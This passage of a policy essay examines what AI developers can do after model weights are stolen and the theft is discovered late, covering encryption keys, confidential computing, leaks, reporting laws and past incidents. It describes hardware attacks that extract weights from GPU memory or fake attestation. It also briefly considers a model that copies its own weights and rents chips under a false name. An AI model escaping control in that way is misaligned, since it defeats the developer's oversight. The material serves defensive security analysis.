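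In December 2024 an intruder copied records of pupils and teachers from PowerSchool, which sells record-keeping software to schools. PowerSchool paid to have the records deleted and received a video that supposedly showed the deletion, but a video cannot prove that no other copy exists. In May 2025 the company confirmed that someone was trying to extort school districts with data from the same theft.

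Krebs on Security reports that an official at Britain's National Crime Agency said LockBit, for years one of the largest ransomware groups, never deleted the data of victims who had paid. The agency had recently seized LockBit's servers, so it could check whether the data was still there, which victims could not do. This weakens the best argument for paying, which is that criminals have a reputation to protect. LockBit had made that argument itself in its ransom notes, saying that nobody would pay in future if it broke its promises.

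A criminal group's concern for its reputation protects victims who pay for a decryption key more than those who pay for deletion, because a victim can test a key. If the key doesn't work, other victims soon hear about it. A victim who pays for deletion can't check whether the group kept a copy, so the group can keep the data without harming its reputation. This probably helps explain why so many victims who pay for a key get data back, while those who pay for deletion have so little assurance that the data is gone.

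These cases don't prove that criminals never delete stolen data. When they do, nothing further happens and nobody writes about it, so the known cases are bound to be the ones where they kept it. But a victim can't tell whether its data was deleted, and an AI company would find it even harder to tell. Stolen patient records usually cause harm when someone publishes them, sells them or uses them against the patients, and the hacked organization may then learn that the promise was false. A thief who had promised to delete a model could keep running it in private for years.

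### The Llama and Mistral leaks

Weights that two companies meant to restrict have already become public. In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, which let people download pieces of the files from one another's computers.

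Meta could hardly have found out much sooner. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to the model's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to remove copies of Llama, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the program down the next day.

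Both sites complied with the takedown requests, which made the weights slightly harder to find. But the requests could not remove the torrent, which had no single host to receive a notice, or the files that people had already saved. By 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published software for running Llama on an ordinary laptop. Meta defended its decision to share the model with researchers, and in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

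Like a freeze on a bank account, a takedown request relies on a company that controls access to what the wrongdoer wants. But the thief needs the bank again to spend the money, while someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs the website.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make the files smaller. In a comment on the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that they remove the model.

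Neither leak is a good test of what a determined company could achieve. Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders, and Mistral described its model as old and made no real attempt to suppress it. A company with a more dangerous model would send more notices and might persuade more sites to cooperate. But it would face the same difficulty with copies on private computers, so RAND was right to describe this kind of loss as irreversible.

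After a secret theft, there may at first be only one stolen copy, and police could in principle seize the computer that holds it. But they would have to find the computer before the thief made another copy, and finding one copy would not show that it was the only one. If the thief were a foreign government, the police would probably never get the chance to look.

The table compares the four kinds of loss when the victim discovers them late.

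| Loss | What the attacker takes | What the victim does after an alarm | What the victim can get back | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files locked by ransomware | The use of the files | Cleans the machines, then restores backups or pays for a key | Usually at least some of the files | A backup out of the attacker's reach, or a working key |
| Fraudulent payment | Money | Asks banks to recall or freeze it | Often part of the money, if the report is quick | The thief needs a bank to move the money |
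| Stolen credential or key | A copy of a secret | Revokes it and issues a new one | Control of future access | A system checks the secret each time |
| Copied weights | A working copy of the model | Removes the intruder and closes the route | Security for other models, but not control of the copy | Nothing: the copy runs without the developer |

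## Conditions under which a stolen copy loses its use

A thief can use a stolen copy without the developer only if they can read the files and have enough chips to run them. If the thief lacks either, detecting the theft may help the developer keep the copy unusable. Even a working copy loses some of its value as other companies release better models.

### Encrypted files

Developers can encrypt stored weights, commonly with a 256-bit key. Guessing such a key could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A thief who has the encrypted file can't use the weights without the key, so detecting the theft before the thief gets the key can still help, even if the whole file was taken weeks ago.

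After such an alarm, the developer would encrypt its own copies with a new key and then destroy every copy of the old key. If no copy of the old key exists, nobody can read the stolen file, including the developer. Revoking a password does less, because it only makes a particular system refuse the password.

Finding every copy of the key is the hard part, because one might survive in a backup, in a server's memory, or with an administrator who kept it for emergencies. At SL2, RAND asks companies to hold all keys in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls who can use them. Only SL5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any alternative way of retrieving a key. Under that policy, a company that lost its only key would also lose the files encrypted with it.

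The key is also much easier to steal than the weights. It is 32 bytes, so a thief can send it out in an instant over even a very slow connection, and a cap on outgoing data would not stop it. Once a thief has the encrypted file, the model's size no longer helps the developer. The alarm helps only if the developer destroys the key before the thief reaches it, and an intruder who reached the weights may be close to reaching the key too.

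Many thieves would not need the decryption key. A storage system typically decrypts files automatically for an authorised account, so someone using an administrator's stolen account might receive the weights in readable form. The weights also have to be readable while the model is running. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models during use, explains that a server loads the weights into its graphics chips' memory when the service starts and keeps them there unencrypted for as long as it runs. The chips read the weights again for every token they produce, and encrypting that memory would slow them down too much.

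The paper describes two attacks that exploit this. In Hermes, a device attached to the link between the main processor and the graphics chip records the weights as they pass. In TunnelS, another computer in the same data centre reads the graphics chip's memory using spare capacity on that link. On the hardware that Jain and colleagues tested, extracting 48 gigabytes took about 45 seconds. The thief would still have to get the data out of the building, but destroying the key would no longer protect it.

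### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data on a machine whose owner or operator might be hostile. It uses special hardware that keeps data encrypted in main memory while a program uses it, and it releases keys only to approved machines.

The check on the machine is called attestation. When the machine starts, its processor calculates a short code from the loaded software and signs it with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The model's owner runs a key server that sends the key for decrypting the weights only if the signature is valid and the code matches approved software. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, so the cloud company that owns the machine should not be able to read it.

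When model weights are encrypted and the owner's server holds the key, a thief who copies the files still needs that key to use them. After an alarm, the owner can stop the server from releasing the key to anyone, then replace it. This is one of the few cases in which a developer can make a stolen copy useless after the theft, but it works only if the server has not already sent the thief the key.

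The experts who advised RAND overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, and RAND requires it at SL4 where it is available. In mid-2024 RAND did not think it was ready for production, and researchers have since found several ways around it.

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on this kind of hardware within weeks of each other. The last, TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory and monitors the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek reported that this can reveal cryptographic keys, including the ones used in attestation. A machine with no protection could then pass as an approved one, and a key server that accepted its attestation might send it the key to the weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, estimates that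 the equipment costs about $1,000, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Some weaknesses don't require such a device, including a flaw Google disclosed in February 2025 that could let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which would stop most criminals working from another country. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that physical access is "exactly the threat model" this hardware is supposed to address. AI companies run many of their models in other companies' buildings. A bribed technician might get physical access to a server, and a government could order a data centre on its territory to let its agents in.

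Confidential computing also has gaps that require no new attack. According to Jain and colleagues, it controls which programs can read a graphics chip's memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, so someone who probed the chip directly might still recover the weights. The protection covers at most a single rack of machines, and one unprotected machine in a larger cluster is enough to break it. It also slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, which Jain and colleagues say is why most companies run their models without it. They have an interest in stressing these limits because they are promoting a different defence, though they present the two as complementary.

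### Weights tied to hardware or a secret layout

A developer could also try to make the weights useless anywhere except on its own machines. Banks already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that perform calculations with a key without revealing it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI. Ideally, the weights would be readable only inside the device, so a thief with the encrypted file would have to steal the device as well. RAND says this still needs research and development.

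CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, tries to get part of this benefit from software alone. Ordinary AI software stores weights in large unbroken stretches of memory, in roughly the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across the graphics chip's memory in two-megabyte blocks. The server keeps a map of where everything is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the link to the chip with meaningless traffic, which leaves less capacity for a thief.

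Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. To make the test demanding, they assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to check against. They copied the chip's memory and, in about eight hours, reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but could not reassemble even 64 megabytes with it. They also imitated the Hermes attack in software, because the real one needs custom equipment. A small classifier reconstructed from the recorded traffic was right about 90% of the time without CloakLM and about 50% of the time with it, which is no better than guessing.

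With the meaningless traffic added, extracting 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. That is still far too little time for a company that needs an hour to respond to an alarm. The model took about 1.1 seconds longer to load per gigabyte, then ran with no measurable slowdown.

For a company that discovers the theft late, the weakest part of this evidence is the eight-hour limit, because a thief who has a copy of the scrambled memory can work on it for years. Trying every order is infeasible, since even 64 megabytes make 32 blocks, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. But thieves could rebuild the model piece by piece if they could tell which blocks belong next to each other, and Jain and colleagues did not test an attack of that kind. Their standard for success is that reassembling the model should take more effort than training an equivalent one, which an eight-hour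 test can't establish for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

CloakLM also depends on the server being secure. An intruder who controls the server can read the map along with the weights, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that no software defence of this kind would stop such an attacker. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

The map is similar to an encryption key, so an alarm raised after the weights are stolen can still help. The map for a one-terabyte model would fill only about a megabyte, so a thief could easily take it too. If the developer learned of the theft before the thief took the map, it could erase the old map and any record of it, and the thief would have to solve the puzzle without it. This protects less well than destroying an encryption key, because nobody knows how hard the puzzle is.

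### The chips a thief needs

A thief with readable weights needs chips with enough memory to hold them. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the largest open-weight models are the best guide. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many H200s a thief would need just to hold a model, depending on how precisely the files store each weight.

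| Size of the model | Two bytes per weight | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 15 chips | 8 chips | 4 chips |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 40 chips | 20 chips | 10 chips |

In practice, the thief would need somewhat more chips, because they also have to store the text of each conversation in progress. Servers often hold eight chips, so even the largest model in the table would fit on about six servers. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the number of chips needed but may make the model slightly worse.

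One server could do a useful amount of work. To produce a token, its chips have to read all the weights that the model uses for that token. An H200 chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight could read a one-terabyte model about 38 times a second. That limits one conversation to about 38 tokens, or 29 words, a second, but each read can serve several conversations at once. With 32 conversations in parallel, the theoretical maximum is about 106 million tokens a day. Real systems are slower than this, though many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster.

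In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost roughly $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised prices. A thief running a stolen model on a few servers would pay more, because large providers use their chips more efficiently.

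Whether a government or a cloud company could deny a thief these chips depends on the thief. A competing AI company already has them. Someone who leaks a model doesn't need any, since each person who downloads it can supply their own. An extortionist can demand money without running the model.

It would be hard to stop a major state from running a stolen model. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China since 2022, against 72% to the United States. China plainly has enough for a few servers. The controls may still limit how many copies of a stolen model it could run. That limit would matter a great deal to a laboratory that wanted thousands of copies doing AI research, but little to an intelligence agency that wanted help with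 a few operations.

A smaller state or a criminal group might have to rent chips to run a stolen model, so cloud companies could check who their customers are and turn away anyone suspicious. This would probably catch some careless thieves. But a thief could use a front company or a hacked account, and a customer who rents two or three servers to run a stolen model looks much like one running an open-weight model. If the thief used confidential computing, it would be even harder for the cloud company to see which model was running.

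Customer checks might be most useful against a model that had copied its own weights. It would have no data centre or legal identity, so it would need to rent chips under a false name, break into someone else's machines or find a person to help.

A late alarm improves these checks a little, because cloud companies then know to look for a stolen model. If one finds it, closing the account stops the model from running there, but the thief can start again elsewhere with another copy of the files.

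### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses its advantage as other models improve. One measure of how fast this happens is the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, because after that anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By this measure, anyone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release date would have been ahead of the free alternatives for about two months. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, 93 days after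 a closed model first reached its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in some areas. In October, the research group Epoch AI compared models' hacking abilities and estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 and the best closed models scored 171, but they caution that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

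The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, since a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. A reasonable range for a stolen public model is therefore two to ten months, depending on what the thief wants it for.

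In Mandiant's espionage cases, spies stayed hidden for a median of 122 days. By the time a company learns that someone stole its best public model, a free model may already have overtaken it. The theft might then matter very little to the company's business.

The danger from the model itself doesn't fade in the same way. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best models at hacking, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A stolen model with the same abilities would have been just as dangerous, no matter how many better models existed.

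Defenders also improve. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. They lose that time if a model is stolen, but its attacks should still become less effective against organisations that keep their software up to date. But if a stolen model can help someone make a biological weapon, newer models elsewhere don't make its advice less useful.

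Second, a theft adds less danger once people can download an equally capable model. A company might then reasonably worry less about a stolen copy, but the public would be no safer, because many more people would have the same abilities. Open-weight models also may not always catch up. AISI warned that its July results did not predict whether these models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in spring. If developers stopped releasing the weights of their most capable models, a thief's advantage could last much longer.

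A stolen copy stays useful for longer if the thief takes it before the model's release. The estimates above all start at a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a thief takes a model three months before its release and open-weight models match it three months after, the thief is ahead of open-weight models for six months. For the first three months, the thief is also ahead of the developer's customers.

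A thief could also make a temporary lead last by using the model to speed up AI research, because the resulting improvements would go into the thief's own next model and remain after the stolen one was out of date. Banerjee adds that if a company had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to extract research secrets by questioning it. A reader of the post doubted this would work, and Banerjee offers no evidence that any model contains such secrets.

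If a company discovers that an unreleased model has been stolen, it can release the model early. Banerjee expects a company would do this if the thief tried to sell access. An early release could protect the company's sales, but it would not stop a thief from using the model in secret. It would also leave less time for safety testing, so a company worried about what the model could do might make the situation worse by hurrying.

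## Shutting the intruder out and warning others after a theft

A company that discovers a weight theft too late to stop it can still use the discovery. Nuclear sites have the same problem when an employee might have taken out a little uranium or plutonium without setting off an alarm. In the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, Sicherhan defines late detection as detection that comes too late to prevent a theft, and names four benefits it can still bring. The site has a better chance of working out what caused an alarm, is less likely to fall for a hoaxer who claims to have stolen material, and can recover stolen material sooner. If its checks find nothing, it can also be more confident that nobody has stolen anything.

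An AI developer can still get all of these benefits except recovery, with some differences. Police can undo a theft of uranium by finding the stolen container, but a developer can't know that it has found every copy of its weights.

### Checking for a theft that has already happened

A nuclear site's records may disagree with its stock because of an error, falsified records or a theft. Similarly, if a developer notices two terabytes of unexplained outgoing traffic, an engineer may have been moving a model to a new cloud provider, or a thief may have been copying it. The cause is easier to establish after a week than after a year, when the engineer may have left and the company may have deleted the logs to save space.

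Good records also help a company detect bluffs. Suppose someone claims to have its newest model and demands $10 million. The company can ask for the weights at a few thousand positions picked at random, then compare the answers with its own files. Someone with only part of the model would get many wrong. The company needs to know whether the theft is real before it warns anyone else, even if it would never pay.

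Theft is harder to rule out for model weights than for uranium. A nuclear site can count and weigh its material to check whether any is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer has to rely on records of who read the files and how much data left the network. If it doesn't keep those records, the absence of an alarm is little evidence that nothing was stolen.

Repeating a check can also give less assurance than it seems to. If each check had a 50% chance of finding a theft, regardless of earlier results, four checks would find about 94% of thefts. But Sicherhan points out that an insider who has fooled a check once, perhaps by falsifying an inventory, will often fool it again. In one of the paper's illustrations, the chance of detection is 50% at the first check, then 10%, 7% and 5%, so four checks would find only about 60% of thefts. An employee who carries out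 a check alone can reduce its chance of finding a theft to almost zero.

The same could happen at an AI company if the administrators who review the access logs are also the people who could most easily copy the weights. Sicherhan's possible improvements include independent inventories and rotating the staff who take them, and both would be easy to adapt to log reviews.

### Closing the ways back in

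Sicherhan also mentions preventing protracted theft, in which someone takes material over a long period. For an AI developer, this prevention is probably the most valuable use of a late alarm, because an intruder who has copied one model may stay to copy the next.

To shut the intruder out, the developer has to work out which machines, accounts and files the intruder reached. It has to close the accounts, delete the hidden software and cut the open connections that give the intruder access. It also has to replace every password and key the intruder could have read, even if nobody seems to have used them, and fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

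Leaving out one of these steps can undo the others. The ShinyHunters attackers who turned one stolen token into full administrative control could have created new accounts and keys, so cancelling the token would not have been enough. Replacing every password would not be enough either if the intruder had left a program on a server that could record the new ones. If the original weakness remained, the intruder could break in again.

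The developer also has to decide when to act. If it closes the first account it finds, the intruder learns of the investigation and may switch to an account the developer hasn't found. If it watches quietly for a week, it may find all the accounts, but the intruder keeps access for that week. If the weights are still being copied, the developer should cut the connection at once, because more data leaves every minute. Once the copy is complete, a short delay does less harm, unless the intruder can reach another valuable model. The developer could reduce that risk by moving its newest weights to an isolated system while it investigates.

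A dishonest employee is harder to shut out, because their access is legitimate and there may be no technical flaw to fix. Until the developer knows who took the weights, it may have to restrict access for everyone who could have copied them, which would slow its research.

### Protecting the next model

How much a developer protects by shutting an intruder out depends on how often the developer produces something worth stealing. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months. An intruder breaks in just after model A is finished, copies it, and then copies each new model as soon as it is ready. If the developer discovers the intruder after one month, the intruder has only A. If the developer takes a year to discover the intruder, the intruder has A, B and C, and also D if it was finished before the discovery.

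An alarm a few days after the copy is too late to protect model A, but it comes almost four months before model B is finished. Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage is 122 days, so in this example a typical discovery would come at about the time the company finished B. Finding the intruder a week sooner could therefore determine whether B was stolen too.

Even after a year, the company would have good reason to act, because it could still protect its most valuable models, D and whatever it was training next. Model A would by then have lost most of its advantage over open-weight models. The intruder might be able to steal a model before it was finished, because developers save intermediate versions during training, and a late one may be nearly as good as the final model.

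An intruder inside the network can also learn how the company builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines the theft of this know-how, which includes new model designs, training methods and ways of running models more cheaply. They point out that someone who steals weights can use one model straight away without doing research, while someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from it but can then apply it to several generations of models.

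File size doesn't protect these insights. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so an intruder can take one in seconds, probably before an alarm. But researchers keep producing new ones, which an intruder who has lost access can't read. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with a language model halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of improvements could reach the same level with about a third of the computing power. One company's secrets would probably save less than that, since researchers published many of the ideas behind the trend.

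According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight may give its owner an advantage for weeks or years, depending on how soon others discover it or find something better. An intruder discovered after a year would therefore hold some secrets that are still useful and others that are outdated.

An intruder who has been removed from the network may still be able to learn how the model was made. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless staff, for example through a casual conversation or a conference talk. The stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

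### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

In spring 2016 a CIA employee stole data from the network where the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its hacking tools. The agency did not know until 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the material. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. Part of the report is public because Sen. Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Department of Justice after it became evidence in a court case, according to his *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

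The task force could not establish how much the employee had taken because the network did not monitor what its users did. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. For an AI company whose models fill two terabytes each, that would range from less than a tenth of one model to seventeen models.

Without logs, the task force had to infer what WikiLeaks had from what it published. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive, but the task force concluded with moderate confidence that it did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older material even though the newer versions would have been easier to use. The folder also held several terabytes, which made it harder to copy out. This is some evidence that a model's large file size would help protect it, though the task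 force's conclusion was an educated guess.

The network's other weaknesses would have made it hard to shut a thief out even after a prompt alarm. Staff shared administrator passwords, so closing one person's account would not have removed that person's access. The agency had no effective controls on removable drives. Users could also reach old data indefinitely, so a single theft could cover years of work. The network met all of the agency's security requirements at the time, so a developer that passes an audit may still have serious weaknesses.

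For a year, the agency couldn't fix these weaknesses in response to the theft or prepare for the exposure of its tools. The center had not prepared any measures to limit the damage if the tools became public. WikiLeaks announced what it had, but the task force thought that if the thief had taken the data for a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

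The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, lost some of its hacking tools at about the same time, but it warned Microsoft, the company best placed to respond. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. On 7 January 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of dozens of NSA tools. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* cites a Washington Post report that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of EternalBlue's theft. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) dates the warning to around January.

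On 14 March, Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on Good Friday (Fortune, 2017). Microsoft could then tell customers that it had already patched most of the flaws behind the published tools (*Protecting customers and evaluating risk*, 2017).

The NSA never got EternalBlue back. After the release anyone could download it, but it no longer worked on computers with the update. Although the warning came too late to protect the tool, Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, credits it with preventing "a true disaster".

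On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS), and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected had computers without the patch or with versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

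Microsoft could have done more for customers with old computers. According to The Register, it had built a fix for Windows XP in February but did not release it widely until after the attack. Releasing it earlier would have made only a modest difference in the NHS, where most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. A critic quoted in the Washington Post report complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. A public warning might have persuaded more organisations to patch sooner, though the NHS alerts had already gone to the people responsible for doing so.

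WannaCry could also have done more damage. A security researcher stopped it from locking more devices that evening by activating its "kill switch", a feature that ordinary model weights don't have.

### FireEye's countermeasures

FireEye, an American security company, gave its warning before anyone was known to have misused the tools stolen from it. A state-sponsored attacker had taken a collection of hacking tools that the company used to test its customers' defences. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) disclosed the theft and published hundreds of countermeasures, mainly descriptions of the tools' files and network traffic that other companies could load into their security software to detect an attack. It also listed the flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could patch them. FireEye did not know whether the thief planned to use the tools or publish them.

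*Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed organisations to countermeasures that FireEye had just released. Neither CISA nor FireEye had yet seen anyone use the stolen tools maliciously, but the countermeasures were too new for this to show how well they worked.

FireEye also had an easier task than the NSA. Its tools used well-known methods and contained no exploits for secret flaws, so it did not have to wait for another company to write a patch. It also expected the theft to add little to the attacker's abilities. Still, FireEye's response shows what an organisation can do if it knows exactly what it has lost and can describe it to others, which the CIA could not do in 2016.

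### How far a warning helps against a stolen model

EternalBlue exploited one flaw in one company's product. A thief could use a stolen model with general abilities to look for a different flaw in every target, so no single patch would stop the attacks. Descriptions like FireEye's would not help much either, because a model can write new code for each attack. The thief might also use the model for something that has little to do with software, such as planning a fraud or designing a weapon.

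The developer still has the model, so it could search widely used software for the flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find, then privately tell the makers of that software. This is the nearest equivalent to the NSA's warning. However, the thief needs only one flaw that the developer missed, and searching so much software would take a lot of computing power and the cooperation of many companies.

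Publishing a fix can also help an attacker whose model can use the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. NHS organisations had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch, and many still failed to do so in time. Organisations might have only days to install a fix if the attacker has a capable model.

If the greatest danger is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is no equivalent of a Windows update to fix the problem. The developer could tell the government in confidence what the model knows and where it has been most useful in tests, so that officials could watch for attempts to buy the materials involved. This monitoring would make an attack harder to carry out, but it wouldn't make the stolen model less capable.

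Warnings about the break-in itself apply more readily to other companies. AI companies use many of the same cloud providers, suppliers and software, so a method that worked against one may work against another. The criminal GTG-50020, for example, took keys from one vendor and then attacked roughly thirty AI companies within days. A victim that shared the method and told the vendor which keys to cancel could protect companies that the intruder had not yet reached. The victim would have to do this within hours, but could do it without knowing what a stolen model might do.

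A developer may have reasons to stay silent. If it announces the theft publicly, the thief learns that it has noticed, and customers and investors may be alarmed. The announcement could also attract buyers by confirming that the stolen weights are real. Warning other AI companies and the government privately reduces most of these problems. But a company will tend to warn too little when it bears the risks and others get most of the benefit, which is an argument for requiring warnings by law.

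### When a developer has to report a theft

The main state laws do not require developers to report every theft of weights. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

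If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But a theft doesn't become a critical safety incident until it has caused an injury. Read literally, the law therefore does not require an urgent warning when a thief has copied a dangerous model but not yet used it to harm anyone.

SB 53 might treat a model that stole its own weights differently. Even if no one is injured, the law also counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

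New York originally chose a broader rule. The earlier text of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, treated the theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced an amendment on 6 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's requirement of death or bodily injury.

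New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, with the same limitation as in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers that fail to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

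The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a warning when it would be most useful. It defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Injury is not part of the definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The first report can be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it doesn't yet know.

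Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires the developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| Rule | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Enacted in September 2025 |
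| New York's RAISE Act | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | If the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, even without injury | 5 days | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |

A report to one of the two state offices might not reach other possible victims. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests and let officials share them with other parts of government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The offices must publish annual summaries without naming the companies, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A summary could help lawmakers decide what to change, but it would come too late to warn another company that uses the same vulnerable supplier.

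The injury requirement is also hard to apply, because a developer that knows someone stole its weights may be unable to tell whether the thief's copy later contributed to an injury. To find out, it would have to recognise its model running on someone else's computers.

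## Tracing a stolen model through watermarks and fingerprints

How a developer can test whether someone is running its stolen model depends on what it can inspect. If the thief has published the files, the developer can download them and compare the weights with its own. If the model runs behind a website, the developer can only send it prompts and study the outputs.

The choice also depends on what the developer did before the theft. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark that the developer puts in the weights beforehand, and it can later show which copy the thief took. A fingerprint is a property that can identify copies of a model. Developers can train one into a model, but every model also picks up distinctive properties during ordinary training. A developer that prepared nothing can still look for those, even if it learns of the theft late.

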